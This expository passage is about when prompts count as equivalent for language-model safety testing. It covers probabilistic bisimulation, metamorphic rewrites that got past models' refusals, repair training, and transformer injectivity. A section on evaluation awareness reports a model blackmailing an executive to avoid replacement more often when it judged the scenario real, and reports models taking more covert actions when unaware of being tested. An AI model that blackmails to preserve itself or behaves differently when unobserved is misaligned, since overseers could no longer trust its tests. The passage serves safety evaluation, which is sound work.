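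Whether a model is regular can depend on how prompts are compared. Carrasco and colleagues give an example based on a list of numbers whose gaps keep growing, such as 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, .... The model can only produce the token a or end the text. After a string of $n$ a's, the next a has probability 0.4 if $n$ is on the list and 0.6 if it isn't.

If the tester compares top tokens, this model has infinitely many classes. For example, adding three a's to the strings of four and seven a's gives strings of seven and ten. Seven is on the list, so the end symbol is the most likely next token, but ten is not, so a is the most likely. The same method separates any two numbers on the list, because adding the gap that follows the smaller number takes it to the next entry but takes the larger number to a point between two entries. Comparing probabilities by two intervals also gives infinitely many classes,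 since 0.4 and 0.6 fall in different intervals. With three intervals, both fall in the middle one and the model has one class, as it does under support equivalence.

With a threshold of 0.15, a finite machine recognises the model under this comparison, because a single-state machine that always gives the token `a` a probability of 0.5 is within 0.1 of the model after every string. Carrasco and colleagues define regularity for a tolerance by requiring that all prompts can be divided into finitely many groups, where all members of a group are related to one another and adding the same token to every member keeps them together in one group. This model has no such division, because infinitely many strings have lengths on the list and no two of them are related. For any two, some continuation leads to a probability of 0.4 after one and 0.6 after the other.

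One direction of the theorem still holds with tolerances. If a finite division exists, a tester can build a machine with one state for each group and give each state the distribution of any member. The other direction fails because two prompts can each be within $t$ of the machine's prediction and still be up to $2t$ apart. If a finite machine matches a model to within 0.15, a tester can therefore conclude only that prompts leading to the same state stay within 0.3 of each other after every continuation.

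The example also shows that two models can be close after every string and still group prompts differently. The one-state machine puts all prompts in one group, while the model it approximates has infinitely many prompts, no two of which are related. With an equivalence relation instead of closeness, two models whose distributions are equivalent after every string have the same classes. If a developer replaces a model with a compressed version whose probabilities stay within 0.15 of the original's, a tester can't assume that the old groups still hold.

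### How small differences add up over a response

All these comparisons except the judge's verdict are made one token at a time, but a user receives a whole response. Total variation can be used to compare distributions over whole responses as well as over single tokens. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. For next-token distributions, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens, so it can be much larger than the biggest difference on any one token.

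For example, suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and one distribution is spread evenly over the first half and another over the second half. No token's probability differs by more than 0.00002, so the two would count as equal even if probabilities were sorted into a thousand intervals. But the distributions have no token in common, so their total variation distance is 1. Language models usually put most of the probability on far fewer tokens, which makes a case this extreme unlikely. Still, a tester who wants to draw conclusions about whole responses should use total variation to compare the next-token distributions at each step.

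Suppose this gap is at most 0.001 after every continuation. We can sample the responses to both prompts together, coordinating the random draws so that the responses agree as often as possible. If they have agreed so far, they agree on the next token with probability at least 0.999. They therefore agree on the first 500 tokens with probability at least $0.999^{500}$, or about 0.606, so the total variation between the 500-token responses is at most 0.394. Adding up the 500 gaps gives a looser limit of 0.5.

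For a gap of $\varepsilon$ and $k$ tokens, the limit is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k \le k\varepsilon$$

Bian and Abate prove this for Markov chains, systems that move between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A language model is a Markov chain if we take the whole text so far as its state. They also prove that no smaller limit holds in general. In their worst case, one starting state never leads to a particular event, while the other leads to it with probability $\varepsilon$ at every step. Similarly, a model might never reveal a password after one prompt, but after another prompt start to reveal it with probability 0.001 at each token. The next-token probabilities are nearly the same for both prompts, but the model gives the password away in 39.4% of 500-token responses to the second.

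Total variation also limits how much a test result can differ between two prompts. If the total variation is 0.394, the probability that a judge finds a violation in the first 500 tokens can differ by at most 0.394. This bound is too weak to be useful, because a representative that never fails could stand for a prompt that fails in more than a third of runs. To keep the difference below 0.01 over 500 tokens, the gap per token has to be about 0.00002.

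The total variation also determines how often the best possible guesser can tell which prompt produced a response. If a fair coin toss decides between the two prompts and the guesser sees one response, the best strategy is right with probability one half plus half the total variation. In this case, the guesser would be right about 70% of the time.

Actual differences may be much smaller than the limit. Bian and Abate approximated a weather model with continuous humidity using one with 2,000 states, then calculated the chance of two rainy days in a row within three days. Their limit on the error was 0.003, and the actual error was about 0.0004. A tester can rely on the smaller figure only after measuring it. For long responses, the limit is too high to be useful. With a gap of 0.001 and 10,000 tokens, the limit on total variation is above 0.9999.

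### Probabilistic bisimulation

Bian and Abate's theorem is about states and builds on probabilistic bisimulation, a relation between states that Larsen and Skou (1989) introduced in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*. *Metrics for Labeled Markov Systems* (Desharnais, Gupta and colleagues, 1999) restates the definition for systems whose transitions carry labels. An equivalence relation on states is a bisimulation if, for every label, any two related states have the same probability of moving into each equivalence class. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them.

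Bisimilar states produce the same distribution over strings, but states with the same distribution aren't always bisimilar. Bian and Abate give an example with two states that both produce "aab" half the time and "aac" the other half. From the first state, the system chooses between b and c at the last step. From the second, it chooses one step earlier, but still outputs a at that step. The states aren't bisimilar because after one step the first system can still end in either b or c, while the second can end in only one of them. Even an approximate version of bisimulation relates them only if it allows a difference of at least 0.5.

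For a bare language model, the two ways of comparing prompts agree. Its state is the text so far, so nothing relevant is hidden. The probability of $\sigma$ after $w$ is the probability of $w\sigma$ divided by that of $w$. If two prompts have the same distribution over responses of every length, this ratio is the same for both whenever $w$ has a probability above zero, as every string does in an ordinary transformer.

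A product built around a model can have hidden state, however. Suppose one chat service randomly chooses between two possible third replies when the conversation begins, while another chooses just before it sends the third reply. If the probabilities are the same, a tester can't distinguish the services using complete transcripts alone. But if the tester can save each service's internal state after the second reply and rerun the rest many times, the first service will always give the same third reply, while the second will give a mixture.

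The right relation therefore depends on what the tester can do. In *A Testing Scenario for Probabilistic Automata*, Stoelinga and Vaandrager hold that a system's behaviour is ultimately what an outside observer perceives, and their scenario leads to a comparison of distributions over strings. In *Probabilistic bisimilarity as testing equivalence*, Deng and Feng (2017) prove that bisimilarity coincides with a simple notion of testing equivalence for a class of finite-state systems, so tests can also characterise bisimilarity if they are strong enough.

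Exact bisimulation has the same weakness as exact equality of distributions. Desharnais and colleagues point out that a slight change in the probabilities is enough to make two systems non-bisimilar, and that having close probabilities isn't a transitive relation. They replace the yes-or-no relation with a metric, which gives each pair of systems a distance. If one system is 0.1 from a second and the second is 0.1 from a third, the first and third are at most 0.2 apart. The metric therefore bounds the total error along a chain of systems, though it doesn't sort them into classes.

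Desharnais and colleagues define the distance using a family of functions, each of which measures from 0 to 1 the degree to which a state satisfies some condition on its future behaviour. The distance between two systems is the largest difference (strictly, the supremum) between the values these functions give their starting states, and it is zero exactly when the systems are bisimilar. The functions include a discount factor $c$, where $0 < c \le 1$. If two systems can each make a single move, with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their distance is $c|p-q|$. If both first make another move with probability 1, the distance is $c^2|p-q|$.

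When $c$ is 1, a late difference counts as much as an early one. Suppose instead that $c$ is 0.9, and a model behaves identically after two prompts for 99 tokens, then always discloses a secret after one prompt and never after the other. The distance is only $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, despite this large difference in behaviour. A safety tester would therefore want $c$ to be 1, but Desharnais and colleagues' procedure for calculating the distance covers only values below 1. They also define an asymptotic metric that compares only the long-run behaviour of two systems.

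For approximate bisimulation, Bian and Abate cite an algorithm that finds the largest such relation in time that grows at most as the seventh power of the number of states, or on the order of $10^{21}$ operations for 1,000 states. Both calculations also require a finite list of the system's states and transition probabilities, which a tester who can only send prompts and read responses does not have.

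## Prompts that ought to be treated alike

Nerode equivalence and its probabilistic versions depend on what a model does, whereas a specification class depends only on what the tester wants. Testers commonly build such classes from:

- paraphrases of one question;
- translations of it;
- changes of format that shouldn't matter, such as an extra blank line;
- different histories that lead to the same situation, such as two conversations after which a computer holds the same files;
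- a test prompt and the real request it imitates.

If a model responds differently to two prompts that a tester has grouped as equivalent, either the model is inconsistent or the prompts deserve different responses. Deciding which is true can take most of the tester's effort.

### Comparing answers with each other

Software testers often lack an oracle, their term for a source of correct outputs. Metamorphic testing instead checks a program's outputs against each other. The tester changes an input in a specified way and checks whether the new output relates to the old one as it should. For example, few people know the sine of 1.3, but $\sin(\pi - x) = \sin x$ for every $x$. If a program gives clearly different values for the sines of 1.3 and $\pi - 1.3$, at least one of them is wrong.

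For a language model, let $T$ be a rewrite and $V(u)$ the verdict on the model's response to $u$, such as "refused" or "answered yes". The test checks whether

$$V(T(u)) = V(u)$$

The tester has to know that $T$ preserves the right answer, but doesn't have to know what the right answer is. Someone with no medical training can ask in two wordings whether two drugs are safe to take together. If the model answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other, one answer is wrong and the class isn't homogeneous. Since replies are random, the tester should compare rates over many samples, not single replies. The tester learns less from agreement, because a model that answers "yes" to everything passes every test of this kind.

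*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) mentions 191 such relations that Cho and colleagues gathered from research on language processing, and seven that Xing and colleagues defined to check whether a model's safety behaviour stays consistent.

Sometimes a change in the input should produce a corresponding change in the output. If the tester swaps options A and B in a multiple-choice question, the chosen letter should swap too. This property is called equivariance, while invariance means that the output stays the same. The forum essay *Alignment from equivariance II* applies the idea to translation. The tester asks a model a yes-or-no question of the form "should I do X?" in English, has the model translate the question into German, and then asks the German version. If the two answers match, as "yes" and "ja" do, the model is language-equivariant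 on that question. For longer answers, the tester asks the model whether each answer is a reasonable translation of the other.

The essay presents this as a way to find out what a model means independently of its wording, but reports no measurements. One weakness is that the same model answers, translates and judges, so a mistranslation can look like an inconsistent moral view, and a lenient judgement can hide a real inconsistency. Translating a prompt can also change the right answer. For example, "What number do I call in an emergency?" has different answers in Germany and the United States, and the language of the question is evidence of where the user is.

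### When a rewrite changes the right answer

Suppose one user asks how to open a locked car without the key and adds, "I've shut my own keys inside." Another asks the same question but adds, "It's my neighbour's, and he mustn't find out." Most measures of text similarity would rate the two prompts as close, but a model should help the first user and refuse the second. A rewrite that changes the stated purpose therefore changes the request.

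Equivalence is harder to judge when a prompt states a purpose that anybody could claim. If the policy is to ignore claims the operator can't verify, adding "I'm a locksmith" to a prompt keeps it in the same class, but it may not if the policy is to give users the benefit of the doubt. The tester therefore needs to settle the policy before writing the rewrites, because otherwise a change in the model's response can't count for or against the model.

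Moshood and colleagues' main example has this problem. In the original prompt, the user asks for the most offensive slurs they could use against Black people, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused. In the rewritten prompt, the user asks what slurs "will be used" against Asian American people. The model listed some, presented the list as possibly useful for education or content moderation, and did so again in all four repeat runs. Moshood and colleagues count this as a failure. However, the rewrite changed the group named and also dropped the user's apparent intention to use the words. The two prompts belong together if the specification says that a model should never list slurs, but the case for grouping them is much weaker if it lets the model explain slurs to moderators.

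Two conversations with an agent (a model that acts through software tools) may leave identical files on a computer. If the user approved further deletions in one and forbade them in the other, the agent should act differently next. Two situations therefore count as the same only if both the state of the machine and what the user has allowed are the same.

### From published claims to failed tests

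Moshood and colleagues took their specifications from the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. System cards are documents in which developers describe a model's behaviour and their tests of it. The researchers looked at three areas: self-harm and mental health, violent and otherwise harmful content, and bias. A program extracted 178 candidate statements, and three researchers accepted 56 as safety claims. They then matched the claims with 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public set of requests that a model should refuse.

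| Claims | Number |
|---|---|
| Safety claims found in the two system cards | 56 |
| Claims that prompting can test | 29 |
| Testable claims that at least one benchmark prompt exercises | 17 |
| Claims exercised by a prompt and contradicted if the model stops refusing | 9 |
| Of those nine, claims with a confirmed counterexample | 6 |

Of the 27 claims that prompting can't test, 18 concern internal behaviour or evaluations that an outsider can't observe or repeat. Twelve of the 29 testable claims had no matching prompt, even though the benchmark covers the same general areas. A switch from refusal to compliance doesn't contradict every claim, because one system card states that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts.

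The two models refused 94 and 93 of the 97 original prompts. The researchers then made 1,836 altered versions with seven kinds of edit, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym, adding or deleting an adjective, paraphrasing the whole request, or naming a different social group. Software rejected ungrammatical versions. It also rejected versions with a similarity score below 0.85 to the original, unless the edit replaced a group. Both models received every version, and three automatic judges voted on each response. The judges flagged 312 apparent changes from refusal to compliance.

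Three people then reviewed all 312 cases. In 159 (51%), they found that the altered prompt no longer had the harmful intent of the original. The prompt kept that intent in 88 cases, and the other 65 were unclear or left the reviewers divided. The reviewers then read the responses to the 135 prompts that had kept the intent or were unclear, and judged that 94 didn't really comply. In only 19 of the 312 cases (6.1%), the prompt kept its harmful intent and the response really complied.

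The edits were much better overall than these figures suggest. In a separate sample of 150 altered prompts, 134 had kept the harmful intent. The figures differ because a model ought to answer a request that has become harmless, so a search for newly answered requests picks out the faulty edits. About 3,400 of the runs used an altered version of a prompt that the model had originally refused. If the sample's rate held for all of them, about 365 would have lost the intent, and the judges flagged 159 of those (more than 40%), compared with 88 of the remaining 3,050 or so (about 3%). A tester who finds that 90% of a random sample of rewrites are sound therefore can't assume that 90% of the apparent failures are sound too.

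The 19 confirmed cases still contradict six of the nine claims that the researchers could check this way. They came from 11 of the 167 combinations of a model and a refused prompt. One confirmed failure refutes a claim that a model always refuses, though it gives little idea of how often the model fails. The true number of failures could be higher than 19, because people reviewed only the responses that the automatic judges had flagged.

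### Different routes to the same situation

With paraphrases, someone has to judge whether two prompts deserve the same response, but in a game or on a street map, the rules settle this. Two sequences of moves that reach the same Othello position allow exactly the same continuations, so they belong in one class. Vafa and colleagues compared taxi routes to test for two kinds of error based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. A model makes a compression error if it allows different continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. It makes a distinction error if it fails to pick out the continuations that are valid after only one of two histories that lead to different states.

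To test compression, the researchers took two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and sampled 30 continuations from the model after one of them. The model passed only if every direction in those continuations had a probability above 1% after the other route. To test distinction, they measured recall, the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the model also treated as distinguishing, and precision, the share of continuations the model treated as distinguishing that truly were.

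| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi: shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi: random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello: tournament games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello: synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A perfect model would score 100% on every measure. The random-walk model shows why both measures are necessary. It separated different states almost perfectly but treated two routes to the same state alike only half the time. The model's compression score was 100% when the researchers compared only the next direction.

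The scores also matched how well the models handled unexpected directions and moves. When the researchers replaced 1% of the directions with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time when they replaced three quarters of its directions. In Othello, replacing 1% of moves with random ones reduced the tournament model's share of valid games from 100% to 66%, while the synthetic-game model's share stayed at 97% or above at every rate tried.

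Vafa and colleagues also gave eight general-purpose language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 0.21, and the best of the eight scored 0.53. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date. The scoring was also strict, because a pair of histories failed if the model judged any of five continuations differently after one history than after the other. Suppose a model understood the puzzle but made random errors in 10% of its judgements. Its two judgements of one continuation would agree 82% of the time, and all five pairs of judgements would agree only $0.82^5$, or about 37%, of the time. A low compression score can therefore come from scattered mistakes as well as from a failure to recognise that two histories are equivalent.

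*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) later examined the internal activity of the random-walk taxi model and found an accurate map of Manhattan. It inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, 94 of which had failed. In all 146, the model's internal state gave the correct shared intersection after both routes. The model began to confuse intersections later, on long rides that were still far from their destination, when its internal signal for the current position weakened. Moving the destination further away, with the two routes unchanged, lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167.

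A model can represent two routes as leading to the same place and still behave differently after them. Prompts that give these routes still aren't equivalent for testing, since a tester who tried only one would miss some failures. But the shared representation changes what a developer should fix, and finding the same internal representation after two prompts doesn't prove that the responses will match.

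*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the 2025 follow-up by Vafa, Chang and colleagues, tested whether models carry the right classes over to new tasks. The researchers gave each state an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained a model on a few labelled examples, and repeated this with many labellings. A model that had learned the states should give the same label to two histories leading to the same state, and often different labels to histories leading to different states. In Othello, the models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next instead of by the position itself. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal moves had similar internal representations. A tester should therefore most suspect a model of confusing two prompts when they allow the same next step but differ later.

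Training can reduce these errors. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 on the Manhattan data, the best score among four training methods. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) studies transformers that write out intermediate steps, and measures compression by how many active neurons are shared by two prompts that lead to the same state. It concludes that the models had recovered the underlying automaton on small state-tracking exercises. These exercises are much narrower than a conversation, where nobody has a list of the states.

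### Building a class from transformations

A tester can also build a class by starting from one prompt and applying rewrites to it. Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Game*, propose treating a benchmark this way instead of as a fixed list. They assume that the rewrites form a group, which is a set of transformations that

- includes the transformation that changes nothing;
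- includes, for every transformation, one that reverses it;
- includes the combined effect of any two of its transformations.

The orbit of a prompt $u$ under a group $G$ is the set of all prompts that the transformations can turn it into:

$$G \cdot u = \{\, g \cdot u : g \in G \,\}$$

Being in the same orbit is an equivalence relation. It is reflexive because one of the transformations leaves every prompt unchanged, symmetric because every transformation can be reversed by another, and transitive because any two can be combined into one. The orbits therefore partition the prompts into classes, and an evaluator can keep drawing new prompts from a class after the developer has seen the old ones.

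Many real rewrites can't be reversed. For example, deleting the sentence about the user's purpose from the question about the locked car turns the forgetful driver's prompt and the thief's prompt into the same question. No transformation can undo this, because it would have to turn one prompt back into two different ones. The tester could still get an equivalence relation by counting two prompts as equivalent whenever a chain of rewrites connects them, with each rewrite followed forwards or backwards, but this would put the driver's and the thief's prompts in the same class.

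Some rewrites can be undone. For example, a tester can add a fixed request for a formatted answer and then remove it. Any rewrites can also be applied one after another, though small changes of meaning may accumulate. Moshood and colleagues allowed chains of edits but compared the wording of each result with the original prompt, which limited how far most chains could drift.

Wang and colleagues tested the group assumption on the models' internal representations of prompts. For 13 rewrites and seven models, they fitted a simple map

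$$x \mapsto \alpha x + b$$

from the representation $x$ of a prompt to that of its rewritten version, where $\alpha$ is a number and $b$ a fixed shift. Using an average over the first layer of each model, the map accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in prompts held back from the fitting. If one rewrite reverses another, their shifts should point in opposite directions. In this layer they nearly did, for all six pairs tested. The lowest score was 0.887, where 1 means exactly opposite.

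The result was much worse at the last token of the final layer, which a transformer uses to compute its next-token probabilities. The lowest score there among the six pairs was negative for four of the seven models, so in each of those models the two shifts pointed partly in the same direction for at least one pair. The test is also incomplete, because reversing the map requires both reversing the shift's direction and multiplying by $1/\alpha$, and the score measures only direction.

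When two rewrites were combined, the fitted $\alpha$ was within 6.4% of the product of their separate values. But a single map of this form accounted for only about 55% of the variation. The researchers also tried a letter substitution that restores the original text when applied twice. The typical score was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is what a random change would give and 1 means that the internal change also undoes itself. They call this suggestive because they hadn't checked what their procedure would give by chance.

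Wang and colleagues conclude that rewrites act like elements of a group inside a model. There is some evidence for this in the early layers, but much less in the final layer. Even a perfect fit would show only that a rewrite changes the representation in a regular way, and the model could still refuse one version of a prompt and comply with the other.

### Repairs that reach only nearby prompts

When a prompt gets past a model's refusals, developers often train the model to refuse it. If that training made the model refuse every prompt in the specification class, finding one failure would be enough to repair the whole class. Wang and colleagues tested whether this happens in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained each model to refuse 47 such prompts, then sampled ten replies to each of 2,999 others.

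Average refusal rates rose a great deal, from 30% to 81% for Llama, from 12% to 86% for Mistral and from 29% to 74% for Qwen. But the rate depended on how far a prompt's internal representation was from the nearest of the 47. The fitted rates were:

| Model | Close to a training prompt | Far from all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 100% | 22% |
| Mistral | 96% | 57% |
| Qwen | 87% | 26% |

These figures use the measure of distance that showed the strongest effect. With a measure based on the last token, Llama's refusal rate fell only from 89% to 49%, and the effect for Mistral was weak with a measure that averages over the tokens. The fitted rates also describe refusals after training, not the increase, so some of the difference between near and distant prompts may have existed before training. Mistral still refused 57% of distant prompts, compared with an average of 12% before training,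 so some of the benefit reached them too. The evidence supports a repair that weakens gradually with distance more than one that stops at a fixed boundary.

Wang and colleagues do use a fixed boundary in their mathematical model, to show how a developer could keep failing new tests. An evaluator and a developer take turns. Training on a prompt fixes everything within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it, and the developer can also train on transformed copies of the evaluator's prompts. In the simplest case, the prompts lie on a circle of circumference 1. The evaluator has five prompts spaced 1/5 apart, and the developer's transformations move a prompt by 1/3 or 2/3. A moved copy never lands closer than 1/15 to any of the evaluator's other prompts, since

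$$\left|\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{2}{5}\right| = \tfrac{1}{15}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/15, the copies don't help, and the evaluator finds a new failure in each of five rounds. Above 1/15, a copy of one prompt can fix the failure on another before the evaluator sends that prompt.

The experiment suggests that the example has some practical relevance, even though real prompts don't lie on a circle. If a developer trains a model on reported failures and a tester then sends the same prompts or close variants, the model can pass the test while still failing on much of the class. After a repair, the tester should therefore choose prompts from the class that differ as much as possible from those the developer has seen.

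### Test prompts and the requests they stand for

Every safety test assumes that a model would treat a real request as it treated the test prompt. The two may have the same wording but different surroundings. For example, a test might include an implausibly tidy set of files, or an invented company whose only emails are those relevant to the scenario. These details shouldn't affect whether a model behaves safely, so they count as irrelevant changes of format. But if a model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in each, the specification class splits in two, and the tester has sampled only one part.

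Models can distinguish evaluations from real use to some extent. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, below a human baseline of 0.92.

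Recognising a test undermines the equivalence only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is evidence that it does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues placed models in a fictional company where a model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. In one version they told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was a test. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was a test. This is only a correlation, since something else in the model's reasoning could have influenced both the conclusion and the choice. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues intervened on the reasoning itself. They report causal evidence that awareness of being evaluated makes models take fewer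 covert actions, and that lack of awareness makes them take more.

If a model recognises every prompt in a test set as a test, adding more prompts of the same kind won't show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one. A tester can use a metamorphic test to check whether this recognition changes the model's behaviour, by adding a sentence stating that the exchange is an evaluation, or removing details that give it away, and comparing how often the model misbehaves. A difference shows that the model treats prompts in the class differently. If there is no difference, the cue may not affect the model's behaviour, or the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

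## Whether a transformer ever treats two different prompts identically

A competent model will give the same answer to "What is 2 + 2?" and "What's 2 + 2?", but a tester who compares next-token distributions exactly can put the two prompts in one class only if every probability agrees to the last digit. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that under idealised conditions different prompts almost never end in the same internal state, even though a transformer repeatedly averages and rescales the numbers it computes from a prompt, and such operations can turn different inputs into the same output.

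### The injectivity theorem

For each token of a prompt, a transformer computes a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and updates it layer by layer. The next-token distribution depends only on the last token's vector after the last layer, which is the last-token state. Write $r(s)$ for the last-token state of prompt $s$. According to the theorem, with probability one,

$$s \neq t \implies r(s) \neq r(t)$$

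for all prompts $s$ and $t$ that fit in the context window. A function with this property is injective. The theorem has four main premises:

- Every component of the model is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Sums, products and exponentials qualify, and so do the smooth activation functions in all 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed. A function with a kink does not.
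- The developer draws the initial parameters from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. A set of parameter settings with zero volume then has zero probability.
- The context window is finite, so there are finitely many prompts.
- The developer trains the model with finitely many steps of gradient descent, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof starts with two different prompts, $s$ and $t$, and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the parameters $\theta$:

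$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(t;\theta) \rVert^2$$

The prompts collide when $h(\theta) = 0$. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper, so we only need to find one parameter setting that separates the two prompts. If they differ in length or in their last token, we can switch off the layers so that the last-token state is the token's own vector plus a vector for its position. If they differ only in earlier tokens, we can make the last token attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ. Each pair therefore has zero probability of colliding at the start of training, and because there are finitely many pairs, the probability that any of them collides is also zero.

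The probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of training steps, because the parameters still have a density. A gradient step is also a real-analytic map, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that it cannot send a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume.

A designer can deliberately make two different prompts collide. If two tokens have exactly the same vector, swapping them changes nothing, and a designer can do something similar with two positions. Nikolaou and colleagues also name quantisation, which rounds numbers to a small set of allowed values, and non-smooth activation functions as possible causes of collisions.

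### From different states to different predictions

The theorem concerns the last-token state, but a tester observes what comes after it. The model normalises the state, multiplies it by an output matrix $U$ to get one score per token, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\mathcal{M}(s) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,N(r(s))\big)$$

These steps could turn two different states into the same distribution. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the output of softmax, and adding a constant to every entry of the state doesn't change the output of some versions of the normalisation $N$.

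Nikolaou and colleagues don't prove that two different prompts never produce the same distribution, but their argument seems to extend to this case. They show that the output steps are real-analytic too, so the difference between two prompts' distributions is also a real-analytic function of the parameters. That function isn't zero everywhere, because we can take a setting where the two states differ by more than a constant and choose a $U$ that is zero except for one row that picks up the difference. The distributions should therefore coincide only on a set of parameters with zero volume, and the argument about training already covers all the parameters, including $U$. Models that reuse their token vectors as the output matrix would need a separate example, because their $U$ can't be chosen freely.

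If this inference is right, no two different prompts are exactly equivalent, so grouping prompts by exact equivalence saves no tests. Their next-token distributions would already differ, so the tester wouldn't need to look for a continuation that distinguishes them.

Prompts that produce different internal states often get the same answer. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The predicted next token was "dog" every time, but the closest two last-token states were 3.5 apart in Mistral-7B and 6.2 apart in Llama-3.1-8B. A tester who recorded only the most likely next token would see no difference between these prompts.

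### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six models or model families: GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-4-mini and TinyStories. They sampled 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia, code and other sources, and compared about 5 billion pairs. They counted a pair as a collision if its two states were less than $10^{-6}$ apart, and no pair came close. The smallest distance in the final layer was 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B and 9.02 for Phi-4-mini. For GPT-2 Small and the smallest Gemma 3 model, they also took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions.

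The results for quantised models depend on whether the parameters or the states are rounded. When Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the parameters of three models to 8 or 4 bits, the smallest distance grew in every case, by a factor of 1.5 to 5.2. A model with rounded parameters can still compute its states at a finer precision, whereas rounding the states themselves can make different states identical. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions with states rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number with 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

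A search like this can only cover a tiny share of prompts, but a count shows that an ordinary 16-bit model must have collisions. If the last-token state consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, it has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values, or about $10^{19{,}728}$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{20{,}000}$ prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of them must share a state and therefore a next-token distribution. The theorem assumes exact real numbers, so this doesn't contradict it. Prompts that share a last-token state can still produce different distributions after the same continuation, because a transformer also reads the vectors of earlier tokens when it processes new text.

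The count doesn't show what the colliding prompts look like, and nearly all of them may be gibberish. But for Llama and Mistral, the closest pairs in the search were mostly code snippets that differed only in extra line breaks at the end.

### Long prompts that become indistinguishable

In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a prompt with a copy that repeats the last token once more. They prove that the two last-token states become arbitrarily close as the prompt gets longer, provided that the token vectors are bounded and the influence of position fades to zero with distance. They call this representational collapse.

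It happens because attention takes a weighted average over the tokens so far, and one more token changes a long average very little. For example, suppose a prompt consists of one 0 followed by $n$ ones, and a model attends equally to every digit. The average is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

which is different for every $n$. However, many models store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which can represent only multiples of 1/256 between one half and 1. With 20 ones the average is about 0.9524, and with 21 it is about 0.9545, but both round to 244/256. From 512 ones onwards, the stored average is exactly 1, and the model can no longer tell from this number how many ones there are.

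A real transformer has many attention heads and layers, so its states don't have to merge this early. Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Google's Gemma 7B by asking how many ones were in a string of ones. Once the string had about 50 digits, adding one more changed the final representation by an amount close to the limit of machine precision. With varied digits, the difference shrank more slowly. In a copying task, putting a comma after every third digit kept the representations well apart.

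Barbero and colleagues also tested a larger model, Gemini 1.5, by asking it for the last digit of a long string of ones ending in a single 0. It began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. It did considerably better when the 0 came first. They link this to the one-way flow of information in a transformer, where each token can affect only later positions. An early token can reach the final state by many routes through the tokens in between, while the last token has only one. Their mathematical result makes this explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because the result is only an upper limit on how much each token can matter and treats the attention weights as fixed. Gemini 1.5 is now an old model, and a newer one may not fail at the same length.

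The injectivity and collapse results can both be true because a distance can shrink towards zero without reaching it, as the gap between $n/(n+1)$ and 1 does as $n$ grows. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the distance between two states is above zero in exact arithmetic, but they don't establish a minimum distance. Barbero and colleagues prove that for certain pairs of prompts, no positive minimum holds at every length. Once the distance is smaller than the rounding step, the computer may store the same numbers for both prompts.

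The measurements also covered different prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues sampled text and found that the smallest distance between prompts' representations in GPT-2 Small rose with prompt length and then levelled off. Barbero and colleagues instead chose strings whose representations should collapse together. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* reports that separation on the hardest pairs shrinks as the context gets longer, which suggests that an average over ordinary text can hide this shrinkage.

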